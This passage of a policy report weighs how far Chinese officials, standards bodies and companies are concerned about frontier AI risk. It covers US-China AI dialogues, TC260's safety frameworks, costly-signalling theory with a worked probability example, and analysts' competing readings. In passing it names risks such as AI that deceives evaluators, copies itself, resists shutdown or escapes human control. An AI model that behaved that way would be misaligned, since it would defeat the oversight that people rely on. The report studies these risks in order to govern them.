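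The diplomats may have disagreed with the experts, or they may not have wanted to discuss limits on AI with a government that was restricting China's access to chips. Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's national security adviser, favours the second explanation. He says Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap".

The United States and China agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. The talks then lapsed. Sullivan blames the new Trump administration, which he says did not seem particularly interested, so the lapse is poor evidence that China was reluctant to continue them.

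Both sides became interested again in the spring of 2026, when the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to break into computer systems alarmed officials in Beijing and Washington. Chinese and American teams discussed AI during trade consultations in September (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Later that month, at a summit in Washington, Xi and Trump agreed on a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and on a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

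The official statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Neither statement defines an incident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu says it could mean a stolen model, an intrusion by an AI agent or a market crash, and asks who will staff each end of the line.

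The channel could be useful for the kind of break-in that TC260 describes in Framework 3.0. If a company's agent got into a hospital network in the other country by mistake, the company's government could quickly explain that this was not an attack, provided it knew about the break-in. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says that both countries would need to make their large AI companies report serious incidents at home. They would then have to agree on when to notify each other and would probably need technical staff. The disclosure duty that the NDRC has announced could meet that reporting requirement in China.

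Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks together and make sure AI always remains under human control. Xi was treating the problem as more than academic, but the phrase was not new, as Premier Li had called human control a red line in January 2024, four months before the talks in Switzerland.

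The American side reported more specific results. Before the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Afterwards he told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That would go well beyond the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons. But the Chinese summary in the same article mentions only human control in general, so Bessent is so far the only source for the military part.

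Trump announced the next day that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), neither the content of the guardrails nor a date for negotiating them was public.

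## When does a published commitment count as evidence of concern?

A commitment counts as evidence of concern if a concerned issuer would be clearly more likely than an unconcerned one to publish it. The Chinese texts are fairly weak evidence by this test, because their issuers gave up little by publishing them. They also come from overlapping groups of people, so several of them together add less evidence than one might expect. The frameworks carry somewhat more weight because TC260 seems to have written them mainly for readers in China.

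### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker gives up nothing by making. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They give private diplomatic assurances as the standard example of cheap talk, and consider them noisy but not worthless evidence. A sentence about runaway AI at the end of a long list of risks is much the same kind of evidence. Somebody thought of it and the other drafters let it stand, but a committee that found the idea far-fetched might have included it anyway, to be thorough or to look up to date.

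A costly signal is harder to fake. In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), Imbrie, Daniels and Toner of CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, define it as a statement or action for which the sender will suffer political, reputational or monetary harm if they back down. This definition is narrower than the four kinds of cost they list, since senders incur two of the four whether or not they back down. A more useful test is whether an insincere sender would have been less willing to bear the cost.

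The four kinds come from *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020), which sorts costs by when the sender incurs them and by whether the amount depends on what the sender does afterwards. The AI examples in the table are CSET's.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does it depend on later conduct? | Example from international politics | Example for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only for breaking its word | A public threat that a leader would be embarrassed to drop | Public commitments to test models |
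| Sunk costs | Now | No | Building a nuclear base in an ally's country | Registration rules for algorithms, large test facilities |
| Instalment costs | Later | No | Maintaining that base | Lasting verification, accounting for AI chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | Now | Yes, the sender recovers some of the cost by keeping its word | Bomb shelters, which make a war less costly if it comes | Investment in models that people can interpret more easily |

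Sunk and instalment costs are evidence only if a pretender would be unwilling to bear them. Patell and Guest argue that a pretender would be willing in the case they consider, because a state that secretly planned to dominate its rivals would gain even more from calming them than a harmless state would. A milder version of this problem applies to China. Its government might want a say in global AI rules even if it had no worries about runaway AI, and giving up some of its experts' time would be a small sacrifice for that.

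Small costs also do little to persuade people. Quek told 1,707 American adults about a country that threatens war over territory, and varied how much the threat cost the country on a scale from 0 to 10. With sunk, instalment and tied-hands costs, a threat that cost 10 was more believable than a free one, but a threat that cost 2 was not. Only reducible costs made a threat more believable even when they were low. The experiments measured beliefs about an imaginary war threat, which is very different from judging an AI policy, but foreign officials may be similarly unimpressed by a document that took little effort to write.

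### What the Chinese texts cost their issuers

| | Tying hands | Sunk costs | Instalment costs | Reducible costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frameworks 1.0 to 3.0 | Almost none, since TC260 recommends and does not promise | Experts' time | Yearly revisions, work on standards | Almost none |
| AIIA commitments | Weak, since the promises are vague | Almost none | Safety teams, testing before each release | Safety work that also improves the product |
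| Seoul commitments | Strong on paper, with thresholds, a deadline and a promise to halt | Almost none | Repeated risk assessments | Safeguards that bring a model below the company's threshold |

Many institutions put some effort into the frameworks, but most of that effort had nothing to do with frontier risk. TC260 would have needed experts and meetings even to catalogue only biased outputs and data leaks, and adding one entry on AI seizing control took almost no extra work. The long appendix on agents in Framework 3.0 must have taken considerably more, so it is better evidence of concern, though much of the appendix would also help a company that only wants its agents to be reliable.

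China has also accepted real sacrifices for other concerns. CSET lists registration requirements as a sunk cost, and China has them for chatbots and image generators. In 2023 Chinese companies delayed chatbot launches for months while the CAC finished its rules, which The Standard takes as a sign that China can hold back deployment when officials believe governance has not caught up. These are costly signals, but the registration tests mostly check for unwanted content, so they mainly show how much Beijing cares about content. If the CAC delayed a popular model because it had resisted shutdown in a test, that delay would be strong evidence of concern about frontier risk.

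The AIIA commitments only loosely constrain the companies that signed them. Breaking a public promise has consequences if somebody can see the breach and wants to punish it. Outsiders can hardly tell whether a company has defined "realistic" risk baselines. The ministry behind the alliance could find out and might care, and Quek cites research suggesting that leaders in authoritarian states also face consequences for breaking their word in public. But there is no public sign that the ministry has punished a signatory.

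A company can also have commercial reasons to look careful. In the interview published by China Daily, Wen Yuheng says adopting the recommendations in Framework 3.0 will help companies win users' trust. If he is right, even companies with no interest in frontier risk have a reason to adopt them. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that companies may assess the costs of a signal differently from governments.

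The Seoul commitments could have been much more costly for the companies that signed them. They also create a reducible cost, because a company that means to respect its thresholds needs expensive safeguards before it can release a dangerous model, while a company that means to ignore them benefits much less from that spending. But the penalty for breaking the promise has been small. Z.ai has so far received little more than criticism and bad grades for not publishing a safety framework.

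In May 2024, though, nobody knew how strictly outsiders would hold companies to a new kind of promise. Z.ai took some risk by signing, so its signature is slightly stronger evidence of its attitude at the time than the mild consequences suggest. But Patell and Guest point out that standard models of costly signals assume a sender's intentions stay fixed, while real decision-makers change their minds or leave.

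Another weakness of the promise to halt, which Patell and Guest discuss in relation to states, is that a fixed penalty deters only while it exceeds the gain from breaking the promise. The more capable a model is, the more a company would lose by shelving it, so fear of damaging its reputation may stop it from releasing a mediocre model but not its best one.

### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are made up to show how the reasoning works. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 30% chance that an issuer is seriously concerned about frontier risk. Out of 1,000 such issuers, the reader would expect 300 to be seriously concerned and 700 not to be.

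Suppose 300 of 1,000 issuers are concerned about frontier risk. Suppose also that 90% of concerned issuers would publish a safety text, and that 60% of unconcerned ones would too, because the text is easy to produce and makes a good impression. Then 270 concerned and 420 unconcerned issuers publish. Concerned issuers make up about 39% of these 690, so seeing the text should raise a reader's estimate of the probability that its issuer is concerned from 30% to about 39%.

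Suppose the act is costly, such as holding back an important model over its safety test results. Many concerned issuers would not do this, so assume a probability of 0.4 for concerned issuers and 0.05 for unconcerned ones. Then 120 concerned and 35 unconcerned issuers would do it, and the belief that an issuer who does it is concerned rises to about 77%.

The act that requires a sacrifice is better evidence than the text, even though most concerned issuers would not perform it. A concerned issuer is 8 times as likely as an unconcerned one to perform the act, but only 1.5 times as likely to publish the text. The reader multiplies the initial odds of concern, 3 to 7, by the ratio for whichever of the two they observe.

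Under the same assumptions, silence would be more informative than text that is easy to publish. Only 30 concerned issuers would publish nothing, compared with 280 unconcerned ones, so silence would lower the belief that an issuer is concerned from 30% to about 10%. If TC260 had left runaway AI out of its frameworks, that would have been stronger evidence against concern than including it is evidence for concern. The absence of an act that requires real sacrifice would lower the belief only to about 21%, because many concerned issuers would also have held back.

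### Several texts from connected authors

The three frameworks and the AIIA commitments are four independent pieces of evidence only if the publication of one text does not make the others more likely, apart from what it shows about the issuers' concern. If they were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, together they would raise the belief from 30% to about 68%.

The frameworks clearly fail this condition. TC260 writes in the preface to Framework 3.0 that the new version builds on the two earlier ones. A committee that already has an entry on runaway AI will probably keep it the next year whether or not anyone is worried, since deleting it would take a decision and might attract attention. Suppose a concerned committee keeps the entry with probability 0.98 and an unconcerned one with probability 0.9. If the first text raised the probability that the committee is concerned to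 39%, the repetition raises it only to about 41%.

The AIIA commitments came from the industry ministry's side, so they are more independent of TC260's frameworks than those frameworks are of one another. But the groups behind the documents overlap. According to Elmgren and colleagues, CnAISDA's leaders include people from CAICT, which led the 2025 revision of the AIIA commitments, and from Shanghai AI Lab, which published its own risk framework. Alibaba and Huawei signed the AIIA commitments and contributed to Framework 2.0.

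The seventeen AIIA signatures are not independent judgements either. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that the Party's aims for AI as a source of national strength seriously constrain individual companies. If a company signs partly because the ministry's alliance expects it to, its signature is weaker evidence of what its own managers think. The other sixteen signatures do little to strengthen that evidence, because those companies had much the same reason to sign.

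New content in a framework is better evidence of concern than the publication of another edition. Framework 3.0 has an entry on models that deceive their evaluators, which TC260 could have left out without anyone noticing. A committee that wasn't concerned would have been less likely to write that entry than to copy an old one.

### Readers at home or abroad

How likely an unconcerned issuer is to publish depends heavily on the intended audience. A government that wants to impress foreigners has a good reason to publish a safety text even if it isn't worried. If this raised the probability that an unconcerned issuer would publish from 0.6 to 0.8, the text in the example would raise the belief that its issuer is concerned only from 30% to about 33%. An unconcerned issuer has less reason to publish a working document for Chinese regulators and engineers. If the probability that it would do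 so were 0.3, the belief would rise from 30% to about 56%.

Sheehan and Singer looked for signs of the intended audience in Frameworks 1.0 and 2.0. Both versions have official English translations, which suggests a foreign audience. So does the text of Framework 2.0, in which TC260 writes that it created version 1.0 to implement China's Global AI Governance Initiative and promote consensus among governments, and calls for countries to share information about emerging threats.

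Other signs suggest that the frameworks are aimed mainly at a domestic audience. TC260 released Framework 2.0 at China's annual Cybersecurity Week, which Sheehan and Singer call a thoroughly domestic event, even though the UN General Assembly met the following week. At the UN meetings, China presented a different project, on spreading AI through other countries' economies. The frameworks have also led to work on domestic standards. Sheehan and Singer conclude that Framework 2.0 is mainly for Chinese standards bodies, ministries and developers, and that it serves as an example for other countries but not as preparation for any specific agreement.

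They are probably right, and their best evidence is the work on standards, because drafting standards takes years and does little to impress foreigners. An English translation takes little effort and shows only that TC260 wanted foreigners to be able to read the text. The reference to the global initiative may be a formality, since Chinese agencies often present their work as carrying out a policy of the leadership. The content also fits a domestic audience, since a text written mainly to reassure Western governments would hardly need entries on "ideological security".

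Framework 3.0 follows the same pattern. TC260 released it at the opening of Cybersecurity Week in Jinan, in one document with Chinese and English versions, and the official notice reprinted by Xinhua again links the earlier versions to the global initiative. OhmyNews notes that the framework came out before the summit between Xi and Trump, but the date is weak evidence of a diplomatic purpose because TC260 had also published the first two versions in September.

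ETV Bharat reports that the foreign ministry cited the new version the next day, when reporters asked about American researchers' warnings. But a spokesperson will cite any suitable document at hand, so this is weak evidence of why TC260 wrote it.

Even when writing for Chinese readers, an official could warn about loss of control without worrying much about it. Agencies compete for responsibilities, and a regulator that names a new danger can argue that it should manage that danger. Still, the argument would be worth making only if superiors took the danger somewhat seriously.

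It is harder to tell whom the company pledges were meant for. The original AIIA commitments came from a domestic alliance that answers to a Chinese ministry, so they were probably meant mainly for Chinese readers. The 2025 revision seems aimed more at foreigners, because it was published under the name of CnAISDA, which mainly addresses them, and added a promise to take part in international discussions. The Seoul commitments were international from the start. Signing them let a Chinese start-up appear beside OpenAI and Google, which would have appealed even to managers who never thought about runaway AI.

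Chinese institutions also send foreigners messages that seem to conflict. On the day TC260 released Framework 3.0, a China Daily editorial called American AI leaders' appeals to slow frontier development a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance, according to Channel NewsAsia's version of *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). A day earlier, the state-run Global Times had called Anthropic's appeal a "Cold War playbook", but it also warned that shutting China out would increase the "risks of loss of control in global AI development". These editorials do not show that Beijing dismisses the danger, because a government could reject an American-led slowdown whether or not it feared losing control of AI.

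## What did China analysts conclude from these texts?

Most China specialists think concern about frontier risk in China has increased since 2023 but still comes second to economic growth. They disagree about how far the concern extends beyond scientists and standards experts. None can observe what the top leaders privately believe, so they infer it from documents, speeches and conversations.

### From scientists to Party documents

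In *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, published two weeks before TC260's Framework 1.0, Sheehan (2024) saw "mounting evidence" that China shared the worry about extreme risks. His conclusion is useful partly because it does not depend on any of the frameworks.

Sheehan first cites statements by Chinese scientists. In 2021 Gao Wen, the director of a major AI laboratory, co-wrote a paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. Gao and his co-authors argued that if such a system improved itself until it far surpassed human abilities, the result would be catastrophic unless people had prepared countermeasures. Two years later Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, now leading members of CnAISDA, warned of human extinction in a paper with Western scientists. Sheehan thinks such statements have more political weight in China than in the United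 States, because Chinese academics sit on government advisory bodies and company executives have less say. Gao, for example, had led a Politburo study session on AI.

Official documents used similar language. In 2021 an expert committee of the science ministry called for AI to remain under human control, and Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative repeated the call in 2023. The two kinds of evidence overlap, since Xue chaired the ministry's committee. Sheehan gives less weight to China's signature on the Bletchley Declaration, which imposed no new requirements. Chinese officials also worried about being left out of international rule-making, which gave them another reason to sign.

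His best evidence is the Central Committee's call in July 2024 for "oversight systems" for AI safety. To work out what the Party meant by anquan, he looked at where the call appeared in the text. It was in a passage on public safety, after food, drugs and biosecurity, while the Party dealt with AI-generated content in a separate section. He concluded that the Party had large-scale threats in mind.

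This gets around the translation problem well, but a large-scale threat could also be an AI system failing in a chemical plant. Among the Party's follow-up texts, an official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms, while an article in the People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, called for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping large general-purpose models controllable. Sheehan therefore left open which risks the Party meant.

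He was even more cautious about the leaders themselves. When Colville asked him in *How China Thinks About AI Safety* (2024) what they understood about AI, he said "we don't really know". He suggested looking at whom they listen to. Yao, for example, had received a personal letter from Xi congratulating him on 20 years of work in China. The letter shows that Xi respects Yao, but not that he shares Yao's views on AI.

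Concordia AI found a closer link a year later. Zheng Nanning, the scientist who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned at the World AI Conference that July that once AI is in charge of its own training, it could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He had not spoken publicly about frontier safety before. It isn't publicly known whether he told the Politburo the same thing, and only one of his conference slides was about safety and governance.

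In the preface to Framework 3.0, TC260 expresses the same worry in very similar words. The phrase may have been common by then, but the similarity fits Sheehan's account of how ideas move from senior scientists into official texts.

### Doubts about enforcement and influence

In the week Framework 1.0 came out, Colville published a more sceptical reading at the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and official language. He called the risk of AI trying to seize control the "final flourish" on a long list of more practical risks. He saw the document as a roadmap or even a wishlist, because TC260 asked for things nobody knew how to achieve, such as models whose reasoning people can fully explain.

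The translation of Framework 1.0 in Colville's article already uses the phrase "not ruled out" about AI competing with humans for control, so the similar hedge in 2.0 was probably not new.

His better argument is that if companies can ignore a binding rule about content, which the CAC cares about a great deal, they can surely ignore advice about runaway AI. The CAC had required watermarks on AI-generated videos since 2022, but some large video companies removed them for paying customers, and the authorities seemed to tolerate this. China has since put new labelling standards into effect, which partly answers this criticism, though they may not be enforced either.

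Geopolitechs sees more progress between the first two frameworks, calling 1.0 a "declaration" and 2.0 an "instruction manual". That is generous to 2.0, which offers little against a model that has already copied itself. The newsletter is less optimistic about policy as a whole. It says the government has become much more cautious about regulating AI, while an intense academic debate continues but seems to have limited influence on policymaking.

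This is hard to reconcile with Sheehan's view that academics have a strong voice. Geopolitechs gives no example of a proposal that the government ignored, but the national AI law would be a reasonable one. An unofficial draft of the law had existed since August 2023, and Sheehan told Colville a year later that the government seemed to have "pumped the brakes". He expected no official text for another two years or more. He was right, because the state planner was still promising to speed up AI legislation in November 2026.

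The two views are compatible if scientists influence what TC260 recommends but have much less influence on what the government requires. In that case, the frameworks are good evidence of what Chinese experts think, but not of what the state is prepared to impose on companies.

### Praise on the regulator's website

Two Chinese experts described the control provisions in Framework 2.0 as a major change. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Lab, called the new version a "major leap" in the logic of governance, according to Jiang. Wang thought the main aim had changed from preventing risks in general to keeping the technology under human control. He also wrote that TC260 wanted to protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival.

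In an explainer that Sheehan and Singer quote, the cybersecurity professor Hong Yanqing similarly considered the passages on extreme risks one of the most important updates, because they brought "existential risks" into policy considerations. His examples were AI that helps develop weapons of mass destruction and AI whose behaviour becomes uncontrollable.

Wang's commentary appeared on the CAC's website, so its praise is worth little as an assessment. The CAC guided the work on the framework and would be unlikely to publish an article calling it a minor update. Wang's employer also studies frontier risk, so it benefits if officials consider the subject important.

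His choice of what to praise is more informative. He emphasised human control and survival, though the CAC would presumably have published a commentary mainly about fake images or help for Chinese industry just as readily. The CAC was evidently willing to let Chinese officials and companies read its framework this way, which makes it harder to dismiss the passages on control as a formality. But a commentary cannot show how much time the drafters spent on the subject or what the CAC will enforce.

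Sheehan and Singer call these explainers an imperfect guide to future regulation but a useful guide to how influential scholars understand the text.

SESEC, the European project that follows Chinese standards and has no ties to the CAC, instead named the finer classification of risks and the new grading principles as the main developments. A standards specialist would look for these, just as a researcher at a safety laboratory would look for human control. The framework contains both, so a reader's choice of the main change reflects the reader's own interests as much as TC260's priorities.

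### More concern, but growth first

In October 2025, Sheehan and Singer found growing attention to extreme risks, citing material TC260 had added on weapons, open models and human control. They also concluded that China "currently weighs development opportunities more heavily than risk", in both its actions and its statements. They expected control of political content to remain the main motive for binding rules.

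They still thought the technical detail mattered. They wrote that Beijing's talk about safety had been mostly symbolic, but that Beijing might be starting to take it seriously by working out risks and countermeasures. This judgment was tentative because they made it only a month after the document's release.

They also point to a motive of the Party's own, which is that an AI that escapes human control would also escape the Party's control. A government that works so hard to control information has reason to dislike that prospect. If this is right, Chinese leaders could take the danger seriously without accepting the arguments that persuaded Western researchers.

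In the same month, Elmgren and colleagues warned that although China had done more about frontier risk than before, this should not count as evidence of "a high absolute level of concern or action". For example, a country that goes from almost no testing for deception to one large study has made great progress but may still be doing very little. They based the warning on how far China lagged behind the United States in safety research and policy, and on how little CnAISDA had done. They wrote that China treated frontier safety as secondary to development and growth, both at home and in its diplomacy.

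Their distinction also resolves much of the apparent conflict with Wang, because Framework 2.0 can be a leap compared with 1.0 and still require much less than the danger warrants.

Singer had been more hopeful about companies in January 2025, when he saw a "surprising consensus" among leading American and Chinese developers on the need for safeguards. He based this on the similar wording of the AIIA and Seoul commitments and on the industry ministry's backing, since promises by Chinese industry usually follow the government's priorities. He acknowledged that the Chinese text lacked red lines. That gap now looks more important than the similarities, because the consensus was mostly about what a responsible company should say, and the companies have published so little about what they would do with a dangerous model.

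In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) argue that Chinese AI policy has cycled between prioritizing growth and control since 2017, depending on how the leadership views China's technological position and its economy. Sheehan gave Colville the example of the CAC's 2023 rules on generative AI, which the CAC softened between the draft and the final version after other parts of the government objected that China could not sacrifice its AI industry to censorship.

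If they are right, a framework published when China is confident is weak evidence of what it will do in a bad year. But TC260 has so far given loss of control more attention in each new edition, with no sign of a cycle. Adding advice to a non-binding document puts little burden on the economy, so the frameworks may be less sensitive to such changes than binding rules are.

Worry about jobs seems more widespread in China than worry about frontier risk. In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan reports that fear of mass unemployment from AI has risen sharply over two years among ordinary people, policy experts and, as far as he can tell, senior officials. The Party now also worries about the public's fear. The evidence of concern about frontier risk comes mostly from scientists, officials and a few executives, so the leadership is probably under much less public pressure to act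 on that risk.

### Collecting the statements of worried experts

Concordia AI has the most detailed record of what Chinese officials, scientists and companies say about AI safety, and it also tries to measure the trend. At the World AI Conference, for example, the share of forums about safety or governance rose from about 8% in 2023 (10 of 133) to 14% in 2024 (15 of 107). But the category includes governance in general, and the 2025 conference had only one more such forum than the 2024 one. At another large technology conference, the Zhongguancun Forum, none of the seven AI forums in 2024 focused on the subject.

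The record is better evidence of what worried experts believe than of how common the worry is. Concordia AI says it focused its review of 2024 on experts who had expressed concern about frontier risks, and it acknowledges that others in China disagree.

*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) has a similar weakness. It was published by MIRI, an American institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, and it also relies on statements by prominent Chinese experts, such as Zeng Yi's warning to the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. But Zeng also signed an open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments, so he is hardly a typical Chinese scientist.

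Concordia AI is also part of the field it describes. It co-wrote Shanghai AI Lab's risk framework, contributed to the accompanying tests and hosted a safety forum at the 2025 conference. Its chief executive, Brian Tse, joined leading scientists there in signing a statement that called for red lines on AI behaviour. The group therefore has an interest in showing that safety work in China is serious and growing.

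Its reports are still fairly restrained. The group wrote that the companies' revised commitments put slightly more emphasis on frontier safety but did not define the risks, and that a summary of Premier Li Qiang's speech offered few updates on China's position. If it only wanted to promote Chinese safety work, it would probably have left these remarks out. Its accounts of who said what are easy to check, but its judgements of a document's importance need more caution, especially when it helped write the document.

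### Is Beijing worried about runaway AI? The debate in 2026

Several AI experts long insisted that China was not "AGI-pilled", as Thompson (2026) puts it in *How China Thinks About AI*. They meant that its government and laboratories did not really believe very powerful AI was imminent. The question became urgent in September, when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development of frontier models.

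*China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026) is the clearest sceptical answer. Chan writes that Chinese leaders and company founders do not warn about superhuman AI as American ones have, and that the danger is not central to Chinese policymaking. Chinese companies also want AI that helps build better AI, but they have less computing power and believe a runaway version of this process is a long way off. Policymakers seem to agree, and concentrate on supply chains and on spreading AI through the economy. They worry more about fake videos of leaders, emotional dependence on chatbots and social unrest. Chan sees only "limited signs" that Beijing is starting to take large-scale threats more seriously.

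He is probably right about priorities, since the tests chatbots must pass before release are mostly about content. But he overstates how quiet Chinese leaders and companies have been. Xi spoke about existential risk in July. According to Concordia AI, the chief executive of the start-up Baichuan compared AGI to nuclear bombs in its potential to cause human extinction at a Beijing conference in 2024. The head of Moonshot AI mentioned that a model might have intentions of its own.

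In Framework 3.0, TC260 writes that AI is already showing signs of runaway self-improvement, which also fits poorly with the idea that Chinese experts consider it a distant prospect. Press summaries can obscure this. For example, the Greek news site Enikos (2026), relaying a Guardian report, describes self-improving AI as a hypothetical danger for now. But TC260's drafters are not the leadership, so Chan's description of the leadership may still be correct.

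In *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Matt Sheehan and Zhuang (2026) found that China's technology and policy circles reacted to Amodei's essay with widespread scepticism. Some sceptics doubted Amodei's motives, and others doubted that a slowdown would work. Some observers instead saw a rejection of any cooperation on safety, because the foreign ministry had called the essay "fearmongering" and state media had attacked it.

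The analysts argue that the anger in the official reaction was mainly about what Amodei said about China. He had combined his proposal with calls for tighter controls on chip exports and warnings about the Chinese Communist Party. Their interpretation is supported by Beijing's lack of official response in June and July, when Sam Altman of OpenAI, Anthropic executives and more than 1,000 employees of AI companies also said that safety might require slower development. However, Amodei's essay was more detailed than those statements and came shortly before a summit between Xi and Trump, so it might have provoked a response even without the passages on China.

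Sheehan and Zhuang add that some influential members of China's AI policy community have expressed in conversation a growing concern about frontier risks, and even an interest in slowing down. This could be better evidence than a public text, because people can say things in private that their institutions would not publish. But Sheehan and Zhuang do not name these people, so outsiders cannot judge how many there are or how much power they have. Some may also have expressed concern out of politeness to foreign researchers. Sheehan and Zhuang say the wider community is "in no way embracing" a slowdown.

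Both of Concordia AI's experts see more common ground. Gabriel Wagner, quoted by Enikos, thinks Amodei and the Chinese government agree more than people assume, citing Framework 3.0's passages on agents, cyberattacks and self-improvement. Tse says in a Channel NewsAsia report that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in how they frame and prioritise them. Chan could accept much of this, since Tse is talking about experts and Chan is talking mainly about politicians and company founders.

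### Where the specialists agree and where they part

Almost all of these specialists would accept that some influential Chinese scientists are sincerely worried, and that the government puts growth first. But foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said in September 2026 that China puts equal emphasis on development and security, ETV Bharat reported. In Framework 3.0, TC260 also promises to give the two equal weight, but a few words later it calls innovative development the first priority.

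The analysts' agreement is less impressive than it looks from the number of publications, because Sheehan and Singer each wrote or co-wrote several of the main analyses and draw on many of the same documents and conferences as Concordia AI. Singer is also one of the three authors who warned against inferring a high level of concern. Colville, Geopolitechs and Chan are more independent, and all three are more doubtful about how much the concern affects policy.

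Analysts disagree mainly about how much expert opinion shows about the leadership's views. Sheehan thinks senior scientists are one way concern reaches top leaders. Geopolitechs doubts that academic debate changes much, and Chan thinks policymakers have other worries. More statements by the same scientists will not settle this, but analysts have suggested several developments that would be more informative.

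| Who suggested it | What to watch | Situation by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sheehan, 2024 | Stronger state institutions for frontier safety | CnAISDA exists but mainly speaks for China abroad |
| Sheehan, 2024 | Rules that make developers test for such risks | Mandatory standard on agents still a draft in September |
| Concordia AI, January 2025 | How the state carries out the Party's call for AI oversight | Promise of faster legislation and a duty to disclose incidents |
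| Elmgren and colleagues, 2025 | Whether companies keep their safety commitments | No known safety framework from a Chinese Seoul signatory |

Most of these developments have been slow, which favours the sceptics so far. The promised legislation is the most important exception.

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, suggests talking to Chinese officials directly as another source of evidence. Americans cannot just take officials at their word when they say they take a risk "very seriously". But he argues that a long technical discussion often shows whether the other side has thought hard about a danger and worked on safeguards. An official who can explain how China tests whether a model evades human control has probably done more than copy a sentence from a framework. Sheehan warns, however, that a government may understand a risk and still not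 act on it.

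## Why do advocates of cooperation and China hawks weigh the same texts differently?

Writers on both sides accept that concern about frontier risk is growing among Chinese experts, and that Chinese companies have done less about it than American ones. They disagree mostly about how the United States should deal with a rival that is partly worried. China hawks, who see China mainly as a threat and prefer pressure to agreements, also worry about what the Communist Party would do with powerful AI that it fully controls, and no safety framework could remove that worry.

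### The case for cooperation

In his 2025 Time article *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, Tse disputes the argument that because China doesn't care about AI safety, America can't either. He mainly cites government actions and leaders' remarks. Xi Jinping chaired a Politburo session that warned of "unprecedented" risks, and the national emergency response plan now lists AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks. Regulators had recently removed more than 3,500 non-compliant AI products from the market. In the first half of 2025, China issued more national AI standards than in the previous three years combined.

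Tse takes his main idea from Ding Xuexiang, China's top technology official, who told the Davos conference in January 2025 that a driver needs working brakes to accelerate with confidence. On this view, Chinese leaders want safety because it lets them develop AI faster.

The emergency plan is his most relevant example because it puts AI alongside other large-scale dangers. The figures for products and standards cover AI in general, so they don't show how much of this work related to frontier risk.

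Even if China is worried, it may not be willing to cooperate. A government can fear a technology and still refuse to limit it, or agree to limits and then ignore them. Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a podcast with Tse and his colleague Kwan Yee Ng, moves quickly from China's concern to its willingness to cooperate. According to its summary, the Chinese government and AI community know about the risks, and international coordination is "therefore quite possible".

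Later advocates of cooperation base their case more on self-interest. Asia Research Institute's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (summer 2026) suggests that a shared instinct for self-preservation may allow cooperation even where formal rules are unachievable.

*America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), an article in Foreign Affairs, makes the most detailed case for cooperation that draws on a Chinese framework. It cites TC260's warnings in Framework 2.0 about weapons, self-replication and open models, and counts the update among China's first "meaningful steps". It also admits that talk about AI risk is still more common than policy.

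The article proposes that the two countries compare how they test models without revealing what the tests find. For example, they could discuss how to run a laboratory experiment on whether AI helps people make dangerous compounds, using harmless substances as stand-ins, but they wouldn't share the prompts that got the model to help. They could also discuss filters and usage limits, but not safeguards that require access to a model's inner workings.

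Sheehan asks for even less in his proposal for "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces risks for its own security, whatever the other does, and the two exchange information about threats and testing. He would treat a binding agreement as a bonus. He would walk away if Chinese officials offered safety measures only in return for looser American chip export controls, because he thinks a half-hearted concession would not make AI safer.

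### The case for keeping China behind

Bill Drexel thinks China's safety culture matters more than its regulations, which he doesn't expect to change how people behave. In *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, he says China's "deficient safety culture, despite the government's regulations" is probably the most dangerous of the factors that shape catastrophic AI risk.

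Drexel and Hannah Kelley made this argument before TC260 published its frameworks. In a 2023 essay for Foreign Affairs, they wrote that Beijing's desire to hasten progress had invited disaster before. *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI* also describes "chronic crisis mismanagement" and a state that makes people forget disasters to avoid a public backlash. A country that hides its accidents has trouble learning from them, and a new list of risks does not solve that problem.

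Drexel concludes that near-equal US and Chinese capabilities would be dangerous, because an uncooperative China would set off a race to the bottom. He wants the United States to extend its lead as far as possible. He rates the potential for cooperation on catastrophic risks as "medium-low", the highest of the four areas he compares. He recommends continuing diplomacy on AI safety, but more discreetly.

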